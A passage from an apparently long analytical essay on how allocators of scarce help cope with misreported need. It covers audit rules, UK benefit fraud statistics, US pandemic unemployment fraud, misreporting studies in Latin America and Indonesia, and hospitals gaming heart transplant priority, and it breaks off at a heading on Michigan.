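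Under Dai and colleagues' adaptive rule, the allocator audits rarely at first and more often as fewer rounds remain. It also audits claimants more often if they rarely win, because they have less to lose from exclusion. To set these rates, the allocator has to estimate how often each claimant would win if everyone were honest. It bases this estimate only on the record of who won, since claimants could easily distort the needs they report. But claimants can also influence who wins, for example by waiting for the early results and lying only if those results favor them.

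The solution is to let claimants challenge the estimates. After each estimate, the allocator asks everyone whether it is badly wrong. If a claimant's estimate is too high, they will face too few audits and can unfairly take rounds from the others, who then have a reason to object. If it is too low, the claimant will face too many audits and can object themselves. When anyone objects, the allocator discards the estimate and audits every win by the claimant it describes until it has a better one. The incentive to object to a low estimate seems weaker than the incentive to object to a high one, since an audit in the model does not harm an honest claimant. Real audits take time and cause worry, which would give claimants a stronger reason to object.

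With this rule, there is an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most K², however many rounds are played. The number of audits grows in proportion to K³ × log T / c, where c is now a minimum level of need that at least one claimant always has. The logarithm appears because the audit rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds left, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows roughly as log T.

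The number of claimants matters much more. Suppose five claimants win equally often and their needs never fall below 0.5. The formula sets the audit rate at 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left, with a maximum of 100%. That comes to about 3,400 audits in 10,000 rounds and 5,800 in 100,000, not counting those needed for the estimates. With two claimants, 10,000 rounds require fewer than 500 audits. The rule therefore suits a few organisations that share something every day better than it suits thousands of households that each apply once a year.

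Dai and colleagues prove that in some cases every rule loses an amount at least proportional to the number of claimants, even if the allocator knows how needs vary. If the allocator makes too few audits, its losses grow nearly as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

The guarantee assumes that the same claimants take part throughout, that needs are independent between claimants and between rounds, and that each claimant's pattern of need never changes. It also assumes that claimants know one another's patterns, though the allocator does not, and that the allocator keeps to its announced rule. The guarantee applies to only one equilibrium, and claimants might settle into a different one. With the simpler rule, which uses a fixed audit rate, the limit on losses holds in every equilibrium.

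Audits do not have to be perfect. If every claimant can shift an audit's result by up to the same amount, they will all exaggerate by that amount, and the neediest will still win. Random errors are more troubling for claimants. In the example with five claimants and 10,000 rounds, each faces nearly 700 audits. If one audit in 1,000 wrongly finds a lie, an honest claimant has about an even chance of being permanently excluded before the end. A food bank or hospital could hardly accept permanent exclusion even for real liars, since the people they serve would still need food and treatment. Temporary exclusion would be more humane, but claimants would have less to lose by lying, so more audits would be needed.

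### Where repetition fails

The threat of losing future help does little to deter someone who expects to need help only once. A person who calls an ambulance for the first time in ten years has almost no future claims to lose, so V is close to zero and no audit rate is high enough to deter a false claim. The same is true of a family about to move away and of anyone in a programme that will close within months. Quotas and budgets fail here too, because people will use up all their high claims and shares if they do not expect to need them later.

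Waiting is also harder for people than for food banks. A food bank that loses an auction for cereal can bid again the next day, but a patient who saves a high claim for a worse week may not live to use it. Feeding America's designers created a committee that could grant extra shares for exceptional needs. Hurricane Katrina struck soon after their deliberations, yet in the years Prendergast studied, no food bank asked the committee for a hearing. That suggests the budgets worked well for large organisations with stocks to draw on, but a household in crisis usually has no such stocks.

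Exclusion and quotas also require the allocator to recognise returning claimants. Someone who can open a second account can escape a ban, and under the scanner rule would have six high reports instead of three.

People whose need is always high are a different problem, because they look like liars. Suppose a third clinic, which treats mostly cancer patients, has a need of 9 in eight weeks out of ten. A quota of three forces it to report a need of 3 in five of those weeks, and it will lose the scanner to clinics with less urgent patients. The allocator could give it a quota of eight, but if a clinic could get a larger quota just by saying its need was always high, every clinic would say so, and the allocator again couldn't tell which claims were true.

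The allocator therefore has to either base the quota or budget on something claimants' statements cannot change, as Feeding America does with local poverty figures, or check the claim of lasting need before accepting it. Even an expensive check may be worthwhile, since one inspection of the clinic's patient records can determine its quota for years, while checking an ordinary claim determines only one week's allocation.

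## How much misreporting do benefit systems find?

The models discussed so far assume that claimants lie whenever they would benefit from it. If many people are honest anyway, an allocator needs fewer checks and penalties than the models imply. Benefit systems offer the most evidence on how honest claimants are, but they mostly measure wrong payments, which can also result from honest mistakes, official errors or stolen identities.

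### How Britain measures fraud and error

Every year, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) takes a random sample of benefit claims and works out what each claimant should have received. For 2025-26 its reviewers examined 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). They check the records government already holds, interview the claimant, usually by phone, and ask for evidence. For means-tested benefits, which depend on income and savings, they ask for statements from all the claimant's bank accounts. Because the sample is random, it can include misreporting that nobody suspected, whereas convictions cover only the cases investigators chose to pursue.

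Reviewers sort each overpayment they find by cause. Official error is a mistake by the department or a local authority. Claimant error is when the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, with no sign of dishonesty. The same failure counts as fraud if the claimant should have understood that it affected the payment and the reviewer has evidence of intent or suspects it. Because suspicion is enough, the fraud figures can include unproven cases.

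Cases where the claimant does not respond are harder to classify. If a claimant never sends the evidence, DWP stops the benefit and at first counts the whole award as fraud. Analysts look at the case again four months later. Until recently, they could not clear Universal Credit claimants who had returned to the benefit, because DWP restored their payments without asking for the missing evidence. DWP now asks for it, and analysts remove the assumed fraud if the evidence is satisfactory. This change cut the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024-25 by £130 million. DWP also leaves £1.1 billion of claims out of its headline figures because the claimants did not take part in a review and it cannot tell why.

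The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025-26, or 3.2% of its spending on benefits, according to its report *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Fraud accounted for 2.2% of spending, claimant error for 0.6% and official error for 0.4%. The rates vary widely between benefits.

| Benefit | Fraud | Claimant error | Official error | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
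| Pension Credit | 3.5% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Universal Credit | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Housing Benefit | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Disability Living Allowance | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| State Pension | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

### Why Universal Credit and the State Pension differ

The State Pension depends mainly on age and on a record of National Insurance contributions, which the government keeps. Universal Credit depends on earnings, savings, rent, children and whether the claimant lives with a partner, any of which can change from month to month. *Report on Accounts* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, notes that this design relies on claimants to provide accurate, up-to-date information. Undeclared earnings, savings and partners account for more than 60% of the money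 Universal Credit loses to fraud.

Official error explains only about a tenth of the gap between the two benefits. DWP attributes the rest to what claimants reported or failed to report. But the two benefits serve different people, and pensioners might be more honest, or their circumstances might change less often.

Pension Credit is a better comparison because, like the State Pension, it goes to people over State Pension age. It tops up their incomes, and DWP overpays 10.0% of it. Unlike the State Pension, it depends on savings, other income and time spent abroad. The comparison is imperfect because Pension Credit claimants are poorer than pensioners in general, but it suggests that dependence on reported circumstances explains most of the gap in overpayments.

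It explains less of the gap in fraud. Reviewers attribute nearly half of Pension Credit overpayments to honest mistakes, mainly about savings, and four fifths of Universal Credit overpayments to fraud. Older claimants may lie less, but reviewers may also find it easier to believe that an 80-year-old forgot a savings account than that a 30-year-old did. The statistics cannot separate these explanations, because they record the reviewer's judgement of intent.

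Some of the reporting that goes wrong is unnecessary. DWP overpaid £62 million because it did not take account of income from other benefits. The National Audit Office (NAO) objects that DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring such income even when its own records show it. Still, the NAO thinks it would not be feasible to get fraud and error below 1% without redesigning the system or paying for much more intensive controls.

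The Universal Credit figure also leaves out the claims that are hardest to verify. About 2 million households receive an extra amount because a health condition limits their capacity for work, and DWP's reviewers cannot currently check whether they still qualify for it. The 8.5% therefore mostly concerns money and living arrangements, which bank statements and tenancy records can help to confirm, and provides little evidence of how accurately people describe illness.

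### When need changes gradually

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of long-term disability or ill health, and reviewers do reassess need for this benefit. DWP lost 0.4% of PIP spending to fraud in 2024-25 and 1.4% in 2025-26. Most of the fraud involved claimants failing to report an improvement rather than inventing a disability.

DWP overpaid a further 3.6% of PIP spending, or £1.03 billion, to people whose needs had lessened so gradually that it did not expect them to know when to report the change. It leaves this money out of the headline rate. Including it brings overpayments to 5.9% of PIP spending, and fraud accounts for less than a quarter of those overpayments.

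Suppose a woman's arthritis eases over eighteen months until she can dress without help, and she doesn't report it. The resulting overpayment can be classified in three ways, depending on what the reviewer concludes about her knowledge and intent. If the reviewer decides that she could not have known when her entitlement changed, the overpayment belongs to the excluded 3.6%. If the reviewer decides that she should have known but meant no harm, it is claimant error. If the reviewer suspects that she kept quiet to protect her income, it is fraud.

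A harsher view of intent cannot by itself explain the rise in fraud, because it would only have moved money into fraud from other categories. Claimant error stayed at 0.7%, and the excluded amount rose from 1.9%. Reviewers therefore found more unreported improvement overall, perhaps because more people got better without saying so, or because reviewers became more willing to conclude that someone had improved. Reviewers examined only 1,384 PIP claims and found about 3 in 100 overpaid, or roughly 40 people, although DWP calculates that the rise is too large to be due to chance.

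Claimants also fail to report changes that would bring them more money. The National Audit Office estimates that people miss out on £0.95 billion of PIP, equal to 3.3% of spending, by not reporting that they need more help. Someone trying to maximise their income would report every deterioration immediately. Much of the failure to report changes, whether improvements or deteriorations, probably comes from inattention, worry about being reassessed, or the difficulty of noticing slow change in oneself.

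### Paying first and asking for proof later

In March 2020 the US Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed workers, contractors and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. State officials can check an ordinary claim by asking the former employer whether the claimant worked there and why they left, but many PUA claimants had no employer to ask. Congress therefore let applicants certify their own eligibility by declaring that they could not work for one of 11 pandemic-related reasons. States approved and paid claims on that basis for the first nine months, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

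In December 2020 Congress began to require identity checks and documents showing past or planned work. New applicants generally had 21 days to send the documents, and existing recipients had 90. Claimants had already filed 81% of all approved claims before the end of that December, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023).

The Labor Department later examined a sample of payments and published an improper payment rate of about 36%. This rate covers more than fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of Labor Did Not Meet the Requirements for Compliance* (2024), 18.5% of the money was known to be improper, including 1.5% in underpayments. The other 17.4% was "unknown", meaning that auditors lacked the documents to tell whether the payment was right. For the department's other unemployment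 programmes in 2023, the unknown share was 1.6%. Self-certification weakened later audits as well as earlier checks, because it left auditors with little evidence to examine.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud across all unemployment programmes, not just PUA, totalled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against federal databases and used a statistical model to allow for what it could not observe. It found higher fraud rates in PUA than in the other programmes.

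The Labor Department replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reports a related objection, that such a small sample can reveal only "fraud risk". GAO answered that it had treated a payment as fraudulent only if it showed several warning signs or the recipient was dead, and that staff had also reviewed the payments by hand.

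States had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments by May 2023, about a twentieth of the low end of GAO's range. That total is surely too low, since investigations are slow and some states had not filed the required reports. GAO's range is probably a better guide to the losses, but it is still an estimate based on warning signs. GAO expects that nobody will ever know the full extent of the fraud with certainty.

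### Stolen identities and exaggerated need

The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* distinguishes eligibility fraud from identity fraud. A driver commits eligibility fraud if he says the pandemic ended his work when he is still driving. If a gang applies in his name without his knowledge, that is identity fraud. Only eligibility fraud resembles the misreporting in the earlier models, where a real claimant has some need and overstates it.

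Much of the visible fraud in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) looks like the work of gangs. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found warning signs in about 1.4 million PUA claims, or 10.8%: suspicious email addresses, Social Security numbers used in several states, and Social Security numbers of dead people. In a sample that GAO reviewed, one email address was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. Federal News Network reports that Maryland blocked about 47,000 fraudulent claims, worth about $500 million, in a single scheme.

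In a companion programme that extended ordinary unemployment benefits and required proof of employment, only 0.8% of claims showed the same signs. The contrast suggests that requiring documents deters thieves, but it exaggerates the effect, because people in the companion programme had already been through the ordinary unemployment system, which had its own checks.

The way states calculated payments also rewarded thieves more than people who exaggerated their earnings. Most states initially paid PUA claimants the minimum amount and planned to adjust it once they had proof of earnings. Until the end of July 2020, a federal supplement added $600 a week to any claim worth at least $1. The underlying benefit averaged $232, so about 70% of a typical payment did not depend on the past earnings the claimant reported. A real freelancer therefore gained little at first by inflating her income, while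 a gang collected a full payment for each name it used.

Banning liars from future help does little against such gangs, because the ban applies to the person whose identity was stolen. Matching Social Security numbers against government records failed to stop some thieves because the stolen details were real. States had to confirm that applicants were who they said they were. Only 35% of the states that GAO surveyed were verifying government-issued identification for PUA in April 2020, compared with 85% at the peak. GAO also warns that a state remains exposed to fraud if it applies a new check only to new claims and not to those it is already paying.

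No agency has worked out how much of the PUA loss came from real people who exaggerated. By March 2023, states had established $20 billion in PUA overpayments and classed less than 5% of that amount as fraud. The rest may include many honest mistakes, but also dishonesty that overstretched investigators could not prove. For unemployment insurance more generally, the U.S. Department of Labor's *improper payments historical information* attributes most improper payments to causes other than fraud.

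### Comparing claims with the facts

To isolate misreporting, researchers need either an independent record of the truth or a change in what people gain by lying. Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, used an independent record from Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families. When the programme expanded to cities, applicants went to an office and described their homes and possessions, and staff then visited those who appeared to qualify. Martinelli and Parker compared what each family had said with what the staff saw.

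About four in five of the visited families that owned a car had not reported it. That rate overstates dishonesty among car owners in general, because those who admitted to owning a car were less likely to qualify and so less likely to receive a visit. Many families also claimed to be better off than they were. Nearly two in five of those without a toilet said they had one, and others falsely claimed to have running water or a concrete floor. These claims could only hurt an application. Martinelli and Parker attribute them to embarrassment, since people mostly invented basic goods that a family might be ashamed to lack.

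Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, detected manipulation in Colombia without knowing any particular household's true circumstances. They studied an index that scored households from 0 to 100 on their housing, possessions, schooling and work. Households below a cut-off, 47 in urban areas, qualified for several programmes. If the answers are honest, about as many households should score just above the cut-off as just below it.

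At first the scores followed this pattern. After the government gave local officials the formula in 1997, many households clustered just below the cut-off, and the number dropped sharply just above it. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that officials used the scores to win votes. Households may have lied too, but they had less opportunity to place a score so precisely. The method detects manipulation only near the cut-off, so it would have missed a household whose score was changed from 70 to 30.

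Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested a milder change in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. Indonesia was surveying 25 million households to decide who should receive help. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. People there might learn that owning these goods could count against them, and hide them or stop buying them.

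Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference later faded. Television sales and actual ownership of SIM cards did not fall. Some people apparently hid their televisions for a while, but there was no sign that they gave them up. Because the experiment changed only the questions, and nobody told households how much a television would affect their score, it does not show what would happen if the government published its formula.

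### What predicts misreporting

The evidence is strongest for ease of checking, because the pattern holds even within a single benefit. Undeclared earnings are the largest source of Universal Credit fraud, and most of that fraud involves self-employment, where no employer can confirm the figure. Comparing types of income within one benefit avoids some of the problems of comparing pensioners with workers.

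The stakes seem to matter too, though none of these studies varied the size of the award. The Colombian cluster formed exactly where a single point decided whether a household qualified. But many wrong claims have little to do with gain. DWP overpays about a third of Pension Credit claims, more than any other benefit it measures, and more than half of those overpayments are less than £10 a week. Few people would plan a deception for so little, so an allocator that treated every discrepancy as a lie would make many false accusations.

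Knowledge of the rule is most dangerous when intermediaries have it. An Indonesian household that guesses that televisions count can change only its own answers, while a Colombian official who knows the formula can change those of hundreds of households. An identity thief who learns which applications get through can submit thousands of similar ones. A benefit system may therefore lose a lot of money to a few people who handle many claims, even if most individual claimants are fairly honest.

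Shame leads people to understate their need, unlike the other influences, which lead them to overstate it. The two kinds of misreporting do not cancel out. In Mexico, a family that hid its car could get money it should not have had, and a family that falsely claimed to have a toilet could lose money it needed. Home visits caught the hidden cars, but staff visited only applicants who seemed poor enough on paper, so the visits could not help families who had already disqualified themselves by claiming things they did not have.

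## How do patients and hospitals influence their place in the queue?

People who claim benefits influence the decision mostly through what they say, but patients waiting for a donor heart tell the allocator very little because their hospitals report for them. A hospital can raise a patient's priority by choosing a different treatment, without reporting anything false. US heart allocation is a well-documented case, because a national registry records patients' treatment and the rules changed on a single day in October 2018.

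### Why priority came to depend on treatment

A doctor's opinion that a patient is very ill is harder to check than whether the patient is on a machine. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that from 1989, the US gave top priority to heart patients in intensive care who needed mechanical support, a ventilator, or drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. This made treatment a signal of need, on the assumption that doctors use risky treatments only on patients ill enough to need them.

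The number of patients in the top tier rose fivefold between 2006 and 2015. Their needs varied widely. Of those with an infected heart pump, 4.8% died waiting, compared with 35.7% of those on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body.

Some of the crowding came from treatment that patients may not have needed. The ethics committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system, discusses the problem in *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018). Hospitals placed more catheters in the artery to the lungs when these began to count towards priority, although the risk of complications usually rules out routine use. Some patients then could not have another catheter because of damage to their blood vessels, and hospitals cited that damage when they asked for top priority anyway.

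The 2018 reform replaced three tiers with six. Patients on ECMO went into status 1, the most urgent. Patients with a balloon pump, a catheter whose balloon inflates and deflates in the aorta to help the heart, went into status 2. Stable patients with a durable implanted pump dropped to status 4, which created the "device game" described earlier. The reform also set clinical thresholds, such as low blood pressure, for some devices. Its planners considered ranking patients by a score, as the US does for livers and lungs, but dropped the idea because a score would take too long to develop and heart devices were changing quickly.

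### What hospitals did after the reform

According to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), critics warned in 2016 that balloon pumps are easy to insert and that hospitals would use them to gain priority. OPTN's committee tightened the criteria but kept the pumps in status 2, because patients with pumps were dying about as often as others in that tier. Those death rates were recorded before pumps brought such high priority, so they could not show who would get a pump afterwards.

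The share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the reform to nearly 40% after it. Ran, Chung and Anderson (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, compared new listings with those from before the reform. They expected hospitals to list 7.0% of candidates in the top two tiers with mechanical support, but hospitals listed 25.5%. Of the 96 hospitals, 91 listed significantly more patients in those tiers than expected, so a few unscrupulous hospitals cannot explain the increase.

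Physician's Weekly reports that, in the year after the reform, use of temporary heart support for patients with heart failure and shock increased at US transplant centres but stayed at about 24% in other cardiac intensive care units. This suggests that the new rule caused the increase, because use should have risen in the other units too if doctors had simply learned that the devices work well. However, the other units had only 136 such admissions over the whole study.

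Some evidence also points against gaming. James and Smith cite a study in which patients with balloon pumps had similar characteristics before and after the reform. If hospitals had started giving pumps to much healthier patients, the average pump patient should have looked healthier. However, Carmack reports that the death rate among waiting patients with pumps had moved closer to that of status 3 patients.

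These findings are compatible if doctors could reasonably treat many patients with either a pump or high doses of drugs. James and Smith note that this choice may be arbitrary or subjective. A hospital could then choose the pump to raise a patient's priority without giving it to anyone obviously too well to need it.

Patients did well overall after the reform. In *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, White, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the share of high-urgency patients not on ECMO who died or deteriorated while waiting fell from 19% to 7%, and that three-year survival after a transplant hardly changed. They believe patients were sicker after the reform, partly because more of them had balloon pumps. But pump use is a poor measure of illness if hospitals were using pumps to gain priority. The share of patients on a ventilator when they joined the list fell from 7% to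 2%, which suggests that some of the improvement came from healthier patients entering the top tiers. Much shorter waits must also have helped.

Choosing a treatment for its priority can also make up for a flaw in the rule. Patients with some rarer heart conditions, such as congenital heart disease, tend to benefit little from the devices that earn priority. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most of them joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because they had received balloon pumps. Some of these patients may have needed a heart as urgently as the others in status 2, and the pump gave them priority that matched their need.

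### How much priority should a treatment earn?

*Rationing through Classification* (Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer, 2025) models an allocator that can see who receives a treatment but not who needs it. The allocator decides in advance how many organs to reserve for patients who have the treatment. Patients, or the hospitals acting for them, then choose whether to have it, and nobody in the model lies.

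Suppose 240 patients are waiting for 60 hearts, and 60 of the patients are in great need. A transplant gives any patient 10 units of wellbeing. Without a transplant, a patient in great need has 2 units with a pump and 0 without one. The other 180 patients have 3 units with a pump and 4 without, because the pump carries risks and does them no good.

If the allocator reserves all the hearts for patients with pumps, everyone gets a pump. Each patient then has a 25% chance of a heart, the same as in a lottery, and 180 patients have a device that harms them. To prevent this, the allocator can reserve only some of the hearts, x, and share the rest among patients without pumps. A patient with less need does no better by getting a pump if

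4 + 6 × (60 − x) / 180 ≥ 3 + 7 × x / 60.

The left side is the patient's expected wellbeing without a pump, and the right side is their expected wellbeing with one. The condition holds when x is at most 20.

| Rule | Chance of a heart, great need | Chance of a heart, less need | Unneeded pumps | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that ignores pumps | 25% | 25% | 0 | 5.13 |
| 20 hearts reserved for patients with pumps | 33% | 22% | 0 | 5.17 |
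| All hearts reserved for patients with pumps | 25% | 25% | 180 | 4.56 |

Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that when patients choose for themselves, the best rule reserves as many organs as it can without tempting those with less need. In this example, the gain over a lottery is small, and giving full priority to patients with pumps is much worse than ignoring pumps.

The allocator can reserve more hearts if the treatment does more harm to people who don't need it. OPTN's committee reasoned similarly when it later tightened the rules for balloon pumps but not for artificial hearts. Implanting an artificial heart requires such invasive surgery that the committee did not expect hospitals to do it just to gain priority.

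Competition between hospitals also affects their incentive to overtreat. A hospital that gives a pump to a patient who doesn't need one reduces its own sicker patients' chances of getting a heart, and a hospital with many patients bears more of that loss. By the paper's formula, the allocator in the example could reserve about 25 hearts if three equal hospitals treated all the patients, but only 21 if ten did. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite a 2018 study of US heart patients that found more overtreatment in regions with more transplant centres.

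Having very few hospitals can cause a different problem. In some of the paper's computations, hospitals treat patients who don't need treatment and leave out some who do. This happens mainly when organs are plentiful and the treatment makes little difference to patients.

### Transplants before review

A hospital can also ask for an exception for a patient who does not meet a tier's criteria, arguing that the patient's need is as urgent as that of others in the tier. Golbus (2023) reports in *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* that the designers of the 2018 reform expected exceptions to become rarer, but that they became much more common. Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) report in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* that the share of transplant recipients with an exception rose from 10% to 32%.

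The patient moves up as soon as the hospital submits the request, and a regional board reviews it later. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined all 11,508 adults for whom hospitals made requests between October 2018 and May 2025, 38% of everyone who joined the list. A request typically took three days to reach the board, and 3,007 patients (26.1%) had received a heart by then. If the boards took another three days to decide, about 43% would have received a heart before the decision.

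The boards approved 96.9% of requests. This could mean that hospitals rarely ask without good reason, or that the boards rarely refuse even weak requests. Hospitals made requests for anywhere from 0% to 100% of their patients, so hospitals' habits probably matter as well as patients' needs.

Boards later denied the requests of 174 patients who had already received hearts. Of the 86 who received theirs in status 2, half would otherwise have been in status 4 and more than a quarter in status 6, the lowest active tier. Ahn and colleagues calculate that 163 of the hearts could have gone to 11,374 other candidates. That total overstates the harm, because each heart could have gone to only one of the roughly 70 people passed over for it. Within six weeks, 1.4% of those passed over had died or become too ill for a transplant, and 34% had received a different heart.

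The allocator cannot take back a transplanted heart if a board later denies the request, but it could penalise the hospital. OPTN's policy is to notify its heart committee when a hospital transplants a patient whose exception was denied, and a second committee can put a hospital on probation. Ahn and colleagues found no public record of whether any hospital faced consequences in these 174 cases.

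Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before patients move up the queue. To address the concern that patients might die waiting for a decision, they point out that only 1.1% died or became too ill for a transplant while their requests were on the way to the boards. But patients with pending requests already had the higher priority, and many got a heart within days, so the figure does not show how many would die if they had to wait for approval. The risk could still be small if boards decided within a day or two.

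### Are the exceptions justified?

If hospitals used exceptions to promote patients who were not very ill, those patients should die less often while waiting than others in the same tier. Coemans and colleagues compared death rates for 17,116 candidates, counting patients who became too ill for a transplant as deaths. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the rate in status 6.

| Tier | Patients who met the standard criteria | Patients with exceptions |
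|---|---|---|
| Status 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| Status 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Status 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Status 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

In the top two tiers, patients with exceptions died about a quarter less often than those who met the criteria. Ahn and colleagues cite similar findings as a reason for concern. Coemans and colleagues point out that a patient with an exception in status 2 was still about three times as likely to die as a standard patient in status 3, so a lower tier would not have suited these patients better. In statuses 3 and 4, by contrast, patients with exceptions were at greater risk than those who met the criteria.

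The figures are good evidence that exceptions as a group reflect real medical urgency. They are weaker evidence about individual requests, because a tier that mixes desperately ill patients with fairly stable ones can have the same average as a tier of moderately ill patients. Coemans and colleagues also had no data on which requests the boards denied. Both teams want a more precise measure of urgency, which would leave fewer patients depending on exceptions.

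### Tightening the criteria

In December 2023 OPTN's board approved stricter rules for balloon pumps and similar devices. Except in emergencies, a hospital must now show that drugs failed to stabilise the patient before it inserted the device. To keep the patient in status 2, it must show every 14 days that the patient could not manage without the device. The committee had considered moving balloon pumps down to status 3, but this would have penalised patients for whom a pump is the best treatment.

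Carmack describes two checks of how the new rules would have affected 2,206 past listings with balloon pumps. In one set of records, 83% of the listings showed no qualifying attempt at drug treatment, and in another, 65% showed none. These figures probably overstate how many patients could have done without a pump, because hospitals had less reason to try the drugs first, or to record that they had, when priority did not depend on it.

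According to OPTN (2025), the rules did not take effect until September 17, 2025, because federal approval of the new data collection took so long. Ahn and colleagues' data end before then. The new requirement also depends on decisions the hospital's own doctors make about which drugs to try, at what dose, and when to call the attempt a failure. Hospitals may turn to exceptions instead. Even before the change, 38% of patients who joined the list with a status 2 exception had a balloon pump.

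OPTN had earlier made it harder for hospitals to extend a patient's time in a high tier on certain grounds. In June, OPTN (2025) reported that two years after the change, the number of extensions on those grounds had fallen by nearly half, but the total time patients spent waiting under extensions had risen. In December, its heart committee was planning changes to the exception policy and the review boards, according to an agenda (OPTN, 2025).

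### Liver scores and what they leave open

Liver allocation once had the same weakness. Patients in intensive care got priority, and many hospitals routinely admitted patients to intensive care just to move them up the list, according to OPTN's ethics paper. It cites a 2010 study by Snyder, which found that hospitals used intensive care more in areas with more competing transplant centres, although the patients there were no sicker. Federal and state authorities accused three Chicago hospitals of falsely reporting patients as critically ill in the 1990s. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties.

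In 2002 the US began ranking liver patients by a score that predicts their risk of dying within three months. The score uses blood tests, such as one for bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails. Patients no longer get higher priority for being in intensive care.

Doctors can still influence the score. Diuretics, which make the body shed water, can raise creatinine, one of the substances the tests measure. Starting dialysis gives a patient the maximum points for kidney failure, even if they don't need it. OPTN's ethics committee did not expect either practice to be common. Both would put patients at some risk, and the gain is harder to predict than the jump in priority from a balloon pump.

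Blood tests also can't prevent exaggerated claims of need if someone misreports the results. In Germany, which ranked liver patients by a similar score, authorities charged a group of transplant providers with exaggerating how ill their patients were. The scandal became public in 2012, and organ donation fell by 20% to 40%, so patients at honest hospitals suffered too. Test results have to come from a source the hospital cannot alter, or an auditor has to compare the reported values with the laboratory's own records.

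Some liver patients, including many with liver cancer, are in more danger than their blood tests suggest, so hospitals can request extra points for them. Since May 2019 a national board has reviewed non-standard requests before the patient gets the points. Ahn and colleagues report that decisions became faster and approval rates fell significantly, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. These findings are the best evidence that reviewing heart exceptions in advance could work, although a few days' delay may be more dangerous for a patient in shock than for most liver patients.

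Ahn and colleagues suggest using a new heart score to help with those reviews. They write that the score, which is based mainly on blood tests, does not rely on the choice of treatment. A balloon pump does not affect it, but ECMO and some other devices do. A hospital could therefore still change a patient's score through its choice of treatment, but only by using devices more invasive than a balloon pump.

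Nobody knows how common unnecessary treatment is. OPTN's ethics committee found no study measuring it, although representatives of the heart, lung and liver committees said they personally believed it happens. The rise in balloon pumps shows that hospitals respond to the rules, but it cannot show how many decisions were medically wrong.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

Lung patients can influence their priority more directly. Their score depends partly on how far they can walk in six minutes and how well they manage everyday activities. A patient who learns that a shorter walk means higher priority has a reason to slow down. The tester would then accurately record a distance that understates what the patient can do.

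Emergency triage relies even more on what patients say. A nurse can measure a patient's pulse and oxygen level but has to ask about pain or dizziness. Telephone and online triage usually rely only on the patient's answers. If "chest pain" brings a call back within minutes and "heartburn" means a wait of several days, a patient who is unsure which one he has will be tempted to report chest pain.

No one knows how often patients exaggerate to emergency staff or online triage tools. The share of urgent cases that turn out to be minor does not measure this. If 100 people report chest pain and 90 have no heart problem, all 90 may still have described real pain, and triage staff would want every one of them to report it. Clinicians' accounts of patients who invent symptoms can show that it happens and how patients do it, but not how often, because staff may miss a convincing lie or mistake a frightened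 patient for a dishonest one.

A better test would compare what patients say before triage with what they tell a doctor once their place in the queue is settled. Symptoms can change between the two accounts, so researchers would also need a comparison group of patients whose answers did not affect their wait. If accounts changed more among patients whose answers did affect their wait, the difference would roughly measure exaggeration.

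## What does distrust cost people who tell the truth?

An allocator that looks for false claims will also flag some honest people, and when most claims are true, it can flag more honest people than liars. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are false. Its detector catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 270 false claims and 485 true ones, so about 64% of the 755 people it flags told the truth.

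The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common lying is. If the agency first tests the detector on old cases in which half the claims are false, only about 5% of the flags will be wrong. The detector is just as accurate on real claims, but 97% of the people it examines are now honest, so a larger share of its flags will be wrong.

A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, but governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands treated similar signals as conclusive.

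### Michigan: silence counted as fraud

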